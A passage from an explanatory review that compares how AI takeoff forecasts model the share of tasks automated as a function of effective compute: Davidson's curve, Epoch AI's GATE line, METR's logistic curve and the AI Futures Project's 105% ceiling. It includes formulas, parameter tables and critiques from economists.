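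The critic then wrote a replacement that matches Davidson's curve at the default settings but sets the lower thresholds at fixed fractions of B, the 20% threshold. The last two columns show what each formula gives for the forecaster who raised top to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7.

| Automated share | Critic's formula | Both curves, default (FLOP) | Davidson's curve, harder top | Critic's curve, harder top |
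|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 × B | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |
| 5% | 0.0373 × B | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 0.139 × B | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | B = top/gap | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × B | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |

On the critic's curve, new information about hard tasks doesn't change the early milestones. Takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with 8.6 on Davidson's curve. Most of that difference probably comes from the formula's higher 50% threshold rather than from the repair to the lower end. The threshold rises by 1.7 OOMs, so AI spends much longer with less than half the tasks automated. Under the same rough assumptions as before, that change alone lengthens takeoff by 23%, compared with a total increase of 28% in the critic's runs.

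The opposite kind of news produces an equally odd result. Suppose 20% automation still takes 10^32 FLOP, but an algorithmic advance then lets AI do all the remaining tasks with almost no extra compute. The gap shrinks to about 1, and Davidson's curve becomes a single step. AI that could have done 10% of the work at 10^31.1 FLOP can now do none of it until 10^32. Wake-up comes 3 years later, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier, although it takes a ten-thousandth of the compute. On the critic's curve, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.

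Davidson's suggested defence, as the critic reports it, is that if tasks lie close together above 20%, that is some reason to think they lie close together below it as well. This is reasonable when the new evidence is about how much tasks differ in general. It doesn't help a forecaster whose evidence is only about the hardest tasks, because a two-parameter curve can't represent that.

The critic also tried the wider tail that Davidson considered more likely, which brought full automation forward by a little over two years. So the shape below 20%, which Davidson chose partly for convenience, shifts the date about as much as some parameters he discusses at length.

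### Does a wider gap bring full automation forward?

One of Davidson's main conclusions is that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. The reviewer found this counterintuitive enough to ask him to flag it wherever it came up. If the effective compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between that and the compute needed for partial automation means AI becomes useful earlier and has longer to speed up its own development.

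If the top threshold is fixed, widening the gap lowers every other threshold, so AI can do at least as much as before at any level of effective compute. Effective compute then reaches the top threshold no later than before, as long as more automation never slows research down. The direction of this effect doesn't depend on Davidson's quantiles, and it is the same for the critic's curve.

The size of the effect depends on the quantiles. Davidson found, by trying different settings, that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. The rough calculation gives almost exactly the same ratio, because each OOM added to the gap lengthens takeoff by 0.42 years and brings full automation forward by 0.63 years. The close match may be partly luck, since the full model includes much more than this calculation. On the critic's curve, an OOM added to an already wide gap lengthens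 takeoff by 0.65 years and brings full automation forward by only 0.35 years, so making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about one year.

Turning this into a claim about the real world requires assuming that whatever widens the gap does not change the other parameters. The critic doubts this, because obstacles that make the later tasks hard to automate may also make AI's output on the easy tasks a poorer substitute for human work on the hard ones. As an illustration, the critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered ρ for R&D from −0.5 to −1.25 and stopped developers from using extra running compute to make up for a smaller training run. Full automation then came later, even though the top was unchanged. The new ρ alone cuts the largest possible speed-up when half of tasks are automated from a factor of 8 to 3.5.

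The counterexample works, but it is fairly extreme. Davidson estimates that allowing extra running compute to replace training compute brings full automation forward by about five years, so removing that option probably accounts for much of the delay. The critic argues for removing it because obstacles to using AI could leave a market only for systems that are cheap to run. This is possible but speculative.

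Davidson's simulations link some of the parameters. He gave the gap a moderate positive correlation with the compute for full automation, reasoning that if the hardest tasks need a very large amount of training compute, the first 20% probably need much less. Learning only that takeoff will be slow is therefore a reason to suspect that full automation is hard, and perhaps to expect it later. The sensitivity analysis in the code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* can't show this, because it changes one parameter at a time and holds the rest at their best guesses. The reviewer asked for tests in which the parameters vary together.

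Davidson's conclusion that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard also depends partly on the curve. He found it difficult to get such a long takeoff when full automation required less than about 10^38 FLOP. A low requirement leaves little room for a wide gap between the start and end of the curve, since the curve has to start above what AI can already do. The critic replies that a shortage of good training data could delay automation of the later tasks, discourage investors and prolong takeoff even if the compute requirement were modest. Davidson lists the absence of data from his model as a limitation, and an axis that measures only effective compute cannot show such a delay.

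## A straight line over log compute: the GATE model

Davidson expected each OOM of compute to unlock more tasks than the one before. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) makes no such assumption and joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line. It is an integrated assessment model, which links a technical process to the whole economy, as some climate models do with carbon emissions. In the model, a planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research on hardware and software, aiming to give households the best consumption over their lifetimes. Chips and research raise effective compute, which automates tasks, and automation raises the output that the planner can invest.

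### Equation 13

The automation curve in *GATE*, equation 13 of the paper, has three pieces:

- f = f_init, where E is at most T/10^Δ
- f = f_init + (1 − f_init) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + Δ)/Δ, where E is between T/10^Δ and T
- f = 1, where E is above T.

T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, Δ is the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and f_init is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start of the simulation. The share stays at f_init until effective compute reaches T/10^Δ. It then rises linearly with the log of compute, reaches 100% at T, and stays there.

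The equation implies a distribution of thresholds in which a fraction f_init of tasks have thresholds below any compute level in the simulation. The rest are spread log-uniformly between the onset and T, so every OOM in that range contains the same number of thresholds. Each doubling in the range also automates the same number of tasks. Going from 10^33 to 2 × 10^33 FLOP automates as many as going from 10^36 to 2 × 10^36, although the later doubling takes a thousand times as much additional compute.

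### Where the default values come from

The simulation starts in 2025, with the largest training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Users of the online version can change the three parameters within limits.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| T, compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest run in 2025 to T | 55% | 40% to 80% |
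| f_init, share automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |

The value of T comes from Cotra's biological anchors. T is 10.8 OOMs above the 2025 run, so the default gap is 5.9 OOMs and the onset is near 10^30.6 FLOP. On that line, each additional OOM automates about 15% of all tasks.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that the evidence for the gap is weak. It bases the default on forecasts that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade, during which training runs would grow by 5 OOMs if current trends continue. For the low end of the range, it supposes that AI could go from insignificance to automating half the economy with 2 OOMs more compute, and doubles this to get a gap of 4 OOMs. Doubling is valid only if the curve is straight, so the low estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

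The starting share in *GATE* has to be above zero, because the compute used for running AI would have no economic value if AI could do nothing at the start. Epoch AI chose 10% by working backwards from spending. By the 2000s, computing accounted for roughly 0.1% of world output. Given the model's production function and its assumptions about what AI workers cost to run, that level of spending is consistent with machines being able to do about 10% of tasks. The paper also cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

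The 10% was therefore chosen to make the model fit past spending, not by checking which tasks AI can do, and it includes old-fashioned software. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin single it out in their podcast (Benzell and Fradkin 2025, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*), where Benzell says he has "no idea where that number is from". The GATE paper does explain the number, but the explanation depends on much of the rest of the model being right.

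### Two meanings of "FLOP gap"

Davidson measured his gap from 20% automation to 100%. In Equation 13, the gap starts at the onset, which by default is the point where AI can do 10% of tasks. The same number therefore gives a steeper curve in *GATE*. With a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson's curve takes 4.9 OOMs to go from 10% to 100%, and *GATE*'s line takes 4. The line goes from 20% to 100% in 3.6 OOMs, so a user would have to set Δ to 4.5 to make that part 4 OOMs long.

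Epoch AI's texts mix the two definitions. The paper and the documentation give a formula for the gap fraction that starts at 20% automation, but equation 13 and the documentation's verbal definition start at the onset. If the default 5.9 OOMs ran from 20% to 100%, the onset would fall from 10^30.6 to about 10^29.8 FLOP, and each OOM would automate 13.5% of tasks instead of 15%. The paper also gives the default gap fraction as 55% in a table and 52% in the text. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the gap, but a forecaster who copies a gap from one model to the other should convert it first.

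### Equal steps with unequal effects

If the gap is 4 OOMs and the other parameters keep their default values, the onset is at 10^32.5 FLOP and each OOM automates (1 − 0.1)/4, or 22.5%, of all tasks. The last column of the table uses the model's default substitutability, ρ = −0.65. Both speed-up columns assume that AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited and that people can move freely to the remaining tasks.

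| OOMs above onset | Automated share | Part of the remaining tasks that the next OOM automates | Speed-up, no substitution | Speed-up, ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 33% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 100% | 4.4 | 44 |
| 3.9 | 97.75% | – | 44 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 100% | – | unbounded | unbounded |

Each OOM removes the same number of tasks from a shrinking pool. The first takes a quarter of what remains and the last takes all of it. If x is the number of OOMs left before full automation, the remaining share is (1 − f_init) × x/Δ, and Amdahl's law gives

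speed-up = Δ/((1 − f_init) × x).

This is a hyperbola in x. Halving the distance to T doubles the speed-up, which grows without bound as the distance goes to zero. So a straight-line rise in the automated share makes research or output accelerate sharply.

Under the growth assumptions of the five-block example, crossing the 4 OOMs takes 1.8 years instead of 4. The first OOM takes more than nine months and the last takes six weeks.

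On the rising part of the line, a 1% increase in effective compute shrinks the remaining share by 1/(2.3x) percent, whatever the gap or the starting share. The upper half of Davidson's curve is also a straight line ending at 100%, so under the same assumptions, the feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself on software alone over the same last stretch before T. The share of tasks AI can already do at the start of that stretch does depend on the gap. It is between 81% and 88% with a gap of 4 OOMs, and between 87% and 92% with the default gap.

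This calculation applies when a modeller uses the line in a model of AI research, as METR's equations would allow. In *GATE* itself, AI does not take over research tasks. Research progress depends on how much the planner spends on it, so automation speeds up research only by making the world richer.

### The curve also sets running costs

Most models use the automation curve once, to turn compute into an automated share. *GATE* also uses it in reverse. Equation 15 gives the computation needed each year to match one human worker on a task:

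R = max(1, θ/C)^m × 10^(15 + 9i).

C is the compute of the largest training run, and i is the task's position between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). θ is the task's threshold, which comes from inverting the automation curve at i. The exponent m, 2 by default, is the number of OOMs of running compute that can replace one OOM of training compute.

The factor on the right is the minimum compute needed to run one AI worker on a task. It rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, a figure loosely based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, which is somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. At these minimums, the 10^28 FLOP a year that the model starts with could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

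The factor on the left is a penalty for using a system with too little training. By default, it can go up to 100,000, which stretches a training run by at most 2.5 orders of magnitude.

With a gap of 4 OOMs and a training run of 10^33 FLOP, AI can do 21% of tasks with the minimum running compute. With extra running compute, it can also do tasks that would otherwise need a training run of up to 10^35.5 FLOP, which raises the share to 77.5%. The hardest of these tasks takes about 10^27 FLOP per worker per year, so even 10^30 FLOP a year would support only about a thousand workers on it. The planner may well leave that task to people until training runs are larger. Each tenfold increase in the training run cuts the running compute the task needs by a factor of 100, until it reaches the minimum.

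The shape of the curve therefore determines how far extra running compute can raise the share of tasks AI can do. On the rising part of the default line, 2.5 OOMs add 38 percentage points from any starting point with at least that many left to gain. Davidson's default curve has nearly the same overall width but bends upwards, so the same 2.5 OOMs would add 29 points at the bottom and 54 just below the top. A modeller who swaps one curve for another also changes what AI workers cost, perhaps without intending to.

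Full automation also becomes possible before training compute reaches T. With the maximum boost from running compute, a training run of 10^34 FLOP is enough to reach 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. The hardest tasks would then need 100,000 times as much running compute as they will once training itself reaches T.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asks for a clearer justification of this trade-off. He points out that larger models generally cost more per unit of text, and asks whether they are supposed to offset this by solving problems more directly. In equation 15, the minimum cost of a task does not depend on the size of the model, so training a larger model can only lower the cost of AI workers or leave it unchanged. Epoch AI acknowledges that a smaller model may sometimes do a simple task more cheaply, but expects this to matter little.

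### Growth before full automation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, world economic growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the paper's definition of explosive growth, requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. World growth has averaged about 3% a year in recent history, and Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* gives a range for growth of 2 to 20 times that rate during the period of automation.

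The line accounts for only part of this. If capital stays fixed and AI labour is unlimited, the model's production function makes output proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65). One more percentage point of automated tasks raises output by about 2.4% at 30% automation and by about 4.1% at 60%. Starting from 30%, raising output by 20% in a year would require automating about seven more points of tasks, which takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute on the default line. Effective compute has recently been growing faster than that. The conversion from compute to tasks therefore makes rapid growth easy to reach, provided that output responds immediately and compute keeps growing.

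The amount of compute depends on the planner, who foresees the whole path of automation and invests accordingly. According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it handles how automation revenue pays for more chip factories better than earlier models do. But the planner starts investing long before that revenue arrives.

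Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with three assumptions that slow growth: research was less rewarding for those who funded it, investors thought automation was equally likely to stop at 30% or reach 100%, and workers could not change tasks. In this version, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation, compared with over 20% at a lower level of automation in the other version. Both versions used the same true automation curve, so the difference comes entirely from the economic assumptions.

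The default simulation also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand, mainly because output would have to rise that fast on average across all sectors, including mining by hand and cleaning. *GATE* includes physical tasks but has no robots, so an AI system that passes a task's threshold can start work without anyone building new equipment. But the model also leaves out productivity growth from other technologies and any research that AI does itself, and these omissions lower its growth estimates. Epoch AI recommends using the results as a qualitative guide, which seems right for the growth figures in particular.

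Both reviews by economists criticise the model for giving every pair of tasks the same, unchanging substitutability. Benzell and Fradkin argue that a minority of tasks with no good substitutes will hold back the economy even if most tasks can replace one another, so they advise users to choose a much lower ρ. Golub expects the relation between people and AI to change as AI improves. For example, AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work, and later supervise or replace them. The default ρ is also poorly supported, because Epoch AI took it from a survey of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, not how easily one task replaces another. In the worked example, the speed-up at 77.5% automation differs by a factor of ten between ρ = −0.65 and no substitution.

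### Is a straight line good enough?

Epoch AI chose a line, which has three parameters, because it is tractable. The planner's problem has no exact solution, so a program has to search for a good investment plan, and each attempt uses the automation curve and its inverse. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says the model has more than forty parameters and is solved by a "clunky variant of gradient descent". The GATE paper says users can replace the line with any function from compute to automation.

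That flexibility is a reasonable answer to complaints about the exact formula, but it gives no reason to believe the default. Benzell and Fradkin say that nothing much justifies the shape, and they wish Epoch AI had spent more effort on it and less on the details of chips and algorithms. They call the curve a sigmoid, or S-shape, although equation 13 is straight except at its two corners. When they lowered the gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin finds it suspicious that the result is so sensitive to a parameter whose value nobody knows. But the change raises the onset about fortyfold, from 10^30.6 to 10^32.2 FLOP, so a one-year delay is fairly small and suggests that the simulated economy increases its compute extremely fast. Epoch AI agrees that T and the gap are among the parameters that matter most.

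Golub is more forgiving about the functional forms in general. He thinks modelling has to start somewhere, and that writing the forms down gives people "a starting point to argue about".

The corners are the least realistic feature. Below the onset, better training doesn't let AI do any new tasks. In the default simulation, the largest training run has to grow by about 2.4 OOMs before automation begins to rise, even with the maximum help from running compute. Epoch AI cites evidence that AI systems can already automate some tasks that older ones could not, so the curve should probably have some slope there. The flat start also means that the return on all early investment depends on later automation. A planner with perfect foresight will still invest on a huge scale, but real investors may want to see AI take over some work first.

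At the upper corner, the slope drops to zero just when the speed-up is rising fastest. Once AI can do every task, further training has no value in the model, so the planner stops training. Epoch AI warns that the model will probably make poor predictions near and after full automation, partly because more training might in reality let AI do valuable things that no human can. The program also advances in one-year steps. If compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, each step on the default line covers 23 percentage points, too coarse to trace the last part of the hyperbola.

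In an optional version of the model, the planner is unsure whether AI can automate every task. It considers several curves that follow the same line and then level off at different heights. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to a limit of half the tasks, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to full automation. Once AI passes the halfway point, the paper's rule raises the chance of the 80% limit to 60% and the chance of full automation to 40%. The documentation instead divides the ruled-out 50% chance equally between the two, which gives 55% and 45%. The planner is still certain of the slope and of T, so this option can't represent a case where the last tasks are achievable but much harder than the rest.

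On a log-uniform curve, the hardest tasks are no further apart in log compute than any others. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI that can do 99% of tasks needs only 11% more effective compute to do all of them, and AI that can do 90% needs less than three times as much. If a few tasks are much harder to automate, such as those that require physical dexterity or years of experience, the real curve would flatten before the top. Even a small group of such tasks would replace the final surge with a long stretch of limited gains.

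## The logistic curve over log compute

Unlike a straight line, a logistic curve flattens as it nears the top, so each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates fewer tasks than the one before, and a few always remain. METR's February 2026 model of AI R&D uses this form. Thomas Kwa wrote it up as a simpler and more cautious version of the AI Futures Project's model, with 8 parameters instead of 33.

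He also distrusted that model's reliance on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Changing one parameter, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the model's predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model instead calculates the share of tasks automated directly from effective compute.

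### The formula and its two parameters

The curve is

f = σ(v(ln E − ln E_half)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the steepness. Writing out σ gives

f = 1/(1 + (E_half/E)^v),

and dividing f by 1 − f gives the odds of automation:

f/(1 − f) = (E/E_half)^v.

Every OOM of effective compute therefore multiplies the odds by the same number, 10^v.

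METR estimates that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Taking AI from 50% of tasks to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the low end of the range and 67 at the high end. Going from 20% to 99% raises the log-odds by about 6, which takes 3.9 OOMs at the low end and 10.9 at the high end. The table gives distances from the halfway point, including those for the middle of the range.

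| Automated share | OOMs from E_half, 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.4 | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| 20% | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 99.9% | 4.5 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

The curve is symmetric, so going from 10% to 50% of tasks automated takes as many OOMs of compute as going from 50% to 90%. Near the top, each tenfold cut in the share of tasks not yet automated takes about 1/v OOMs.

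METR infers E_half from its assumption that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI R&D in January 2026, rather than estimating it directly in FLOP. If the share was 50%, E_half was the effective compute of the best AI at that time. If the share was 25%, the odds were one to three and had to triple to reach 50%, so E_half was 3^(1/v) times that compute, or between 5 and 101 times depending on v.

### Speed-up and odds

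Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − f), which equals 1 + f/(1 − f). On a logistic curve that levels off at exactly 100%, this means

speed-up − 1 = f/(1 − f) = (E/E_half)^v.

The left side is the labour that AI adds, measured in multiples of the human workforce. At E_half, AI adds one workforce, so research labour doubles. With 1/v at 2.85, it adds about 5 workforces at 2 OOMs above E_half, 25 at 4 OOMs and 127 at 6. The speed-up keeps growing but stays finite at every finite level of compute, unlike on a straight line.

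If effective compute grows at a constant rate, speed-up − 1 grows exponentially at v times that rate. METR assumes that effective compute grew 13-fold a year in early 2026, with a factor of 2.6 from chips and 5 from algorithmic efficiency. At that pace, speed-up − 1 doubles every 4.9 months if 1/v is 1.5, every 9 months if it is in the middle of the range, and every 14 months if it is 4.2.

The AI Futures Project relied on this pattern for a simple model in a 2026 update to its forecasts. The model assumes that the uplift AI gives to coding, minus 1, grows exponentially until a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Its three parameters are the current uplift, the doubling time and the uplift required to reach that point, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2, 5 months and 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,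 or 21 months. In the full model, the logistic curve has a ceiling above 1, so the doubling time shortens as full automation approaches.

The identity is exact only if tasks can't substitute for one another. With substitution, the speed-up becomes

(1 + (E/E_half)^v)^(1 − 1/ρ).

At ρ = −2 the outer exponent is 1.5. Speed-up − 1 still grows at v times the growth rate of compute well below the halfway point, but at 1.5v times that rate well above it, and the speed-up still doesn't diverge.

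Some evidence suggests that zero substitution is too strict. In a later METR note, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, instantaneous coding would let them at most double their other work. If code is also useful only in fixed proportion to that work, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, but a rough correction for that still leaves a 4.4-fold increase.

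Kwa concludes that ρ is probably at least −1, because a lower value would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it. The argument fails if researchers write much of the extra code because it's fun. It also covers only two broad kinds of work, so it doesn't establish how well any two research tasks replace each other. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. But if ρ were −1 across all tasks, the speed-up at 50% automation would be 4, twice what the no-substitution model gives.

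The identity also describes labour, and the pace of research rises far less because of the exponent α in METR's equation. At 99% automation, research runs only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. The exponent is higher if AI makes each researcher faster instead of adding more workers in parallel. For that case, Kwa cites Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55, which means researchers must become 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of R&D.

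### A limit on the feedback loop

The feedback loop can sustain itself on software alone only where h, the percentage fall in the remaining share per 1% rise in effective compute, exceeds β/α. For a logistic curve,

h = v × f.

So h rises with automation but never exceeds v, whereas on a straight line it grows without limit near the top.

The loop therefore sustains itself only if the return to research effort, α/β, is greater than 1/v. In METR's ranges, α/β is at most 1.2 and 1/v is at least 1.5, so the loop never sustains itself. METR attributes this to the strictly logistic curve and to leaving out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The result also depends on the ranges for the other parameters. With the highest return that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.9, and the steepest curve in METR's range, the loop would sustain itself once AI could do 79% of the tasks.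 The equations would then give infinite effective compute at a finite date, even though humans would still have some tasks left at every finite level of compute.

Economists worked out the steady case, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, before AI forecasters used it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), a fixed number of researchers concentrates on an exponentially shrinking set of tasks as automation proceeds, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. This raises the economy's long-run growth rate but doesn't make growth explode.

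On the upper part of a logistic curve, steady growth in compute leads AI to take over a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. With METR's parameters and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that fraction would be between 46% and 82%, compared with less than 2% in the simulation Aghion and colleagues use to illustrate steady growth. They modelled the whole economy, not just AI R&D, and much of the disagreement between AI forecasters and economists such as Jones and Tonetti is about whether AI R&D is much easier to automate than other work. Aghion and colleagues also say they have no strong views on how to model the pace of automation. They chose a constant fraction because it leads to balanced growth, so their model isn't evidence that automation will follow this path.

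### The forecast: 99% automation in 2032

METR runs the model many times, drawing each parameter from a triangular distribution, in which values become less likely towards the ends of the range. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Growth in chips slows from a factor of 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058.

The note gives the median date for 99% automation of AI R&D as late 2032 in its introduction and mid-2032 in its list of findings. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high, and in most simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. These gains don't require full automation, since the curve never reaches 100%.

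The date of 99% automation depends mostly on the curve and on how fast compute grows, and only modestly on the feedback loop. With an automated share of 37.5% in January 2026 and 1/v at 2.85, the middle of both ranges, 99% automation is 6.3 OOMs away. If compute grows a constant 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. This is only about a year before the simulated median, presumably because the help from AI and extra staff roughly offsets harder research and slower growth in chips. One reader turned off algorithmic progress and found that the model still reached 99% by 2045 through growth in chips alone.

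The same calculation shows why steepness matters so much. The transition takes 2.7 years with a share of 50% and a 1/v of 1.5, but 9.3 years with a share of 25% and a 1/v of 4.2. In METR's sensitivity analysis, steepness and β, the rate at which further improvements get harder, have the largest effects. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and a 1/v above 3.6 delays it to 2036. The split between labour and compute in research matters little because both grow quickly.

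METR infers that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. This seems too confident, because values of 1/v between 3.6 and 4.2 are inside its own range and would be enough by themselves to put the date after 2036. According to the note, the researcher David Rein would start the range at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which would make the median later. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone could test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

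### Reasons for the shape

METR gives two reasons for choosing a logistic curve. One is that it is the simplest function that maps every real number to a value between 0 and 1. This is a reason to try it first, but simplicity can't settle the choice, because other simple functions do the same and have different tails. Davidson suggested trying a log-normal distribution of thresholds. If it has the same 50% and 73% points as the logistic curve and 1/v is 2.85, AI reaches 99% an OOM earlier than on the logistic curve and 99.9% more than 2 OOMs earlier.

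The other reason is Kwa's intuition that, once AI does more than half of the research, each unit of progress in capabilities will automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. The logistic curve has this property only in its upper tail. The fraction of remaining work automated per unit of ln E is v × f, which is half of v at 50% automation and nine-tenths of v at 90%.

In the discussion of the note, one reader restated the idea in terms of failure. When E is much larger than E_half, the share of tasks that AI fails at is very nearly (E_half/E)^v, so it falls as a power of effective compute. At 90% automation this approximation gives 11.1% instead of 10%, and at 99% the approximate and exact values are almost identical. The reader also found a power law intuitive and thought it fitted data on how AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

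Neither version of the argument says anything about the lower half of the curve. Many curves have the same kind of tail without being symmetric, for example

f = 2^(−(E_half/E)^v).

On this curve, too, AI eventually automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks per OOM, so Kwa's intuition fits both curves equally well. With 1/v at 2.85, AI can do 87% of tasks at 2 OOMs above the halfway point, compared with 83% on the logistic curve, but only 3% at 2 OOMs below it, compared with 17%.

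### An exact logistic from random draws

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, by Jacob Hilton, gives a deeper argument for the logistic form. A long task contains many subtasks, and Hilton assumes that its difficulty depends on the hardest one. He represents the task as n random numbers and the AI as m random numbers from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest number is greater than the task's highest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI succeeds with probability m/(m + n), which is a logistic function of ln m − ln n with a steepness of 1.

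If m is proportional to compute, this gives a logistic curve over log compute. Hilton points to research on the board game Hex, in which an AI with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, as the formula implies. He also checked the prediction against METR's data on software tasks, with task length as n. The fitted steepness for 14 AI models ranged from 0.7 to 1.1, fairly close to 1. Hilton concedes that the picture is crude, since AI can also fail at a subtask that isn't the hardest.

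The derivation covers tasks of a single difficulty, but AI R&D contains tasks of many difficulties, and its automation curve is an average over all of them. Averaging flattens the curve, which could explain why METR's values of v (0.24 to 0.67) are well below 1. The averaged curve is also no longer exactly logistic. Its shape depends on how the difficulties are distributed, which is what the modeller set out to learn. For example, if no task were harder than some limit, the remaining share would eventually fall in inverse proportion to compute, with a steepness of 1. The steepness can stay below 1 only if there is a long tail of ever harder tasks.

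### The problem of symmetry

Data on task length can't settle whether the curve is symmetric either. Hamilton (2026) objects that fitting a logistic curve means assuming that going from 10% to 50% success is about as hard as going from 50% to 90%. He compared it with a Weibull curve, a standard form in survival analysis, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as a task goes on. The logistic fitted better for 7 language models and the Weibull for the other 7. The two curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success.

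The logistic and Weibull curves differ greatly at high reliability. According to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the tasks AI can complete 99% of the time are only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, which he says don't favour either curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

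The comparison bears on automation curves because a Weibull curve over task length becomes the asymmetric curve above when plotted over effective compute, if the length of task that AI can handle grows as a power of that compute. But AI's success rate on tasks differs from the share of tasks it automates. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix. Some tasks are also worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Both effects could make the automation curve flatter than the success curves.

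The lower half of the curve affects a forecast that starts in 2026, even though by METR's estimate AI has already covered much of it. Forecasters can observe the steepness there, and a logistic fit applies that steepness to the top. Suppose the true curve is the asymmetric one, and a forecaster measures how much compute it takes to go from 25% to 50% automation. Fitting a logistic curve to those two points gives a steepness about 1.6 times the true value in the upper tail. The forecaster would then expect AI to go from 50% to 99% with about two-thirds of the OOMs it actually needs.

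## Whether the curve ever reaches 100%

An automation curve reaches 100% only if there is a hardest task and AI can do it with a finite amount of effective compute. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI each choose that amount in advance, so their curves reach 100%. METR's logistic curve never does, because its model always includes a harder task. A curve can also level off below 100% if no amount of compute would let AI do certain tasks.

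Nobody can observe the top of the curve yet, so modellers choose its form by argument or for convenience. In some economic models, this choice determines whether wages collapse and growth explodes.

### A ceiling of 105%

The AI Futures Project uses a logistic curve that does have an end. Its model, which it released in December 2025 and revised in the summer of 2026, has an automation curve for coding, one part of AI R&D. The curve rises towards a default ceiling of 105%, and the model cuts it off at 100%:

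f = min(1, 1.05 × o/(1 + o)), where o = (E/E_half)^v.

E_half is now the compute at which f is 52.5%, half the 105% ceiling. The extra five percentage points don't represent any tasks, since AI can't do more than 100% of them. They are included only so that the curve crosses 100% instead of approaching it forever.

Setting f to 1 gives o = 20. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, AI reaches full automation when ln E is 3/v above its value at the midpoint. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of METR's range, that is 3.7 OOMs above the midpoint. For any ceiling c above 100%, f reaches 1 at o = 1/(c − 1), so full automation takes more effective compute the closer the ceiling is to 100%.

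The ceiling also changes how the speed-up grows. The remaining share is (1 − o/20)/(1 + o), and Amdahl's law then gives

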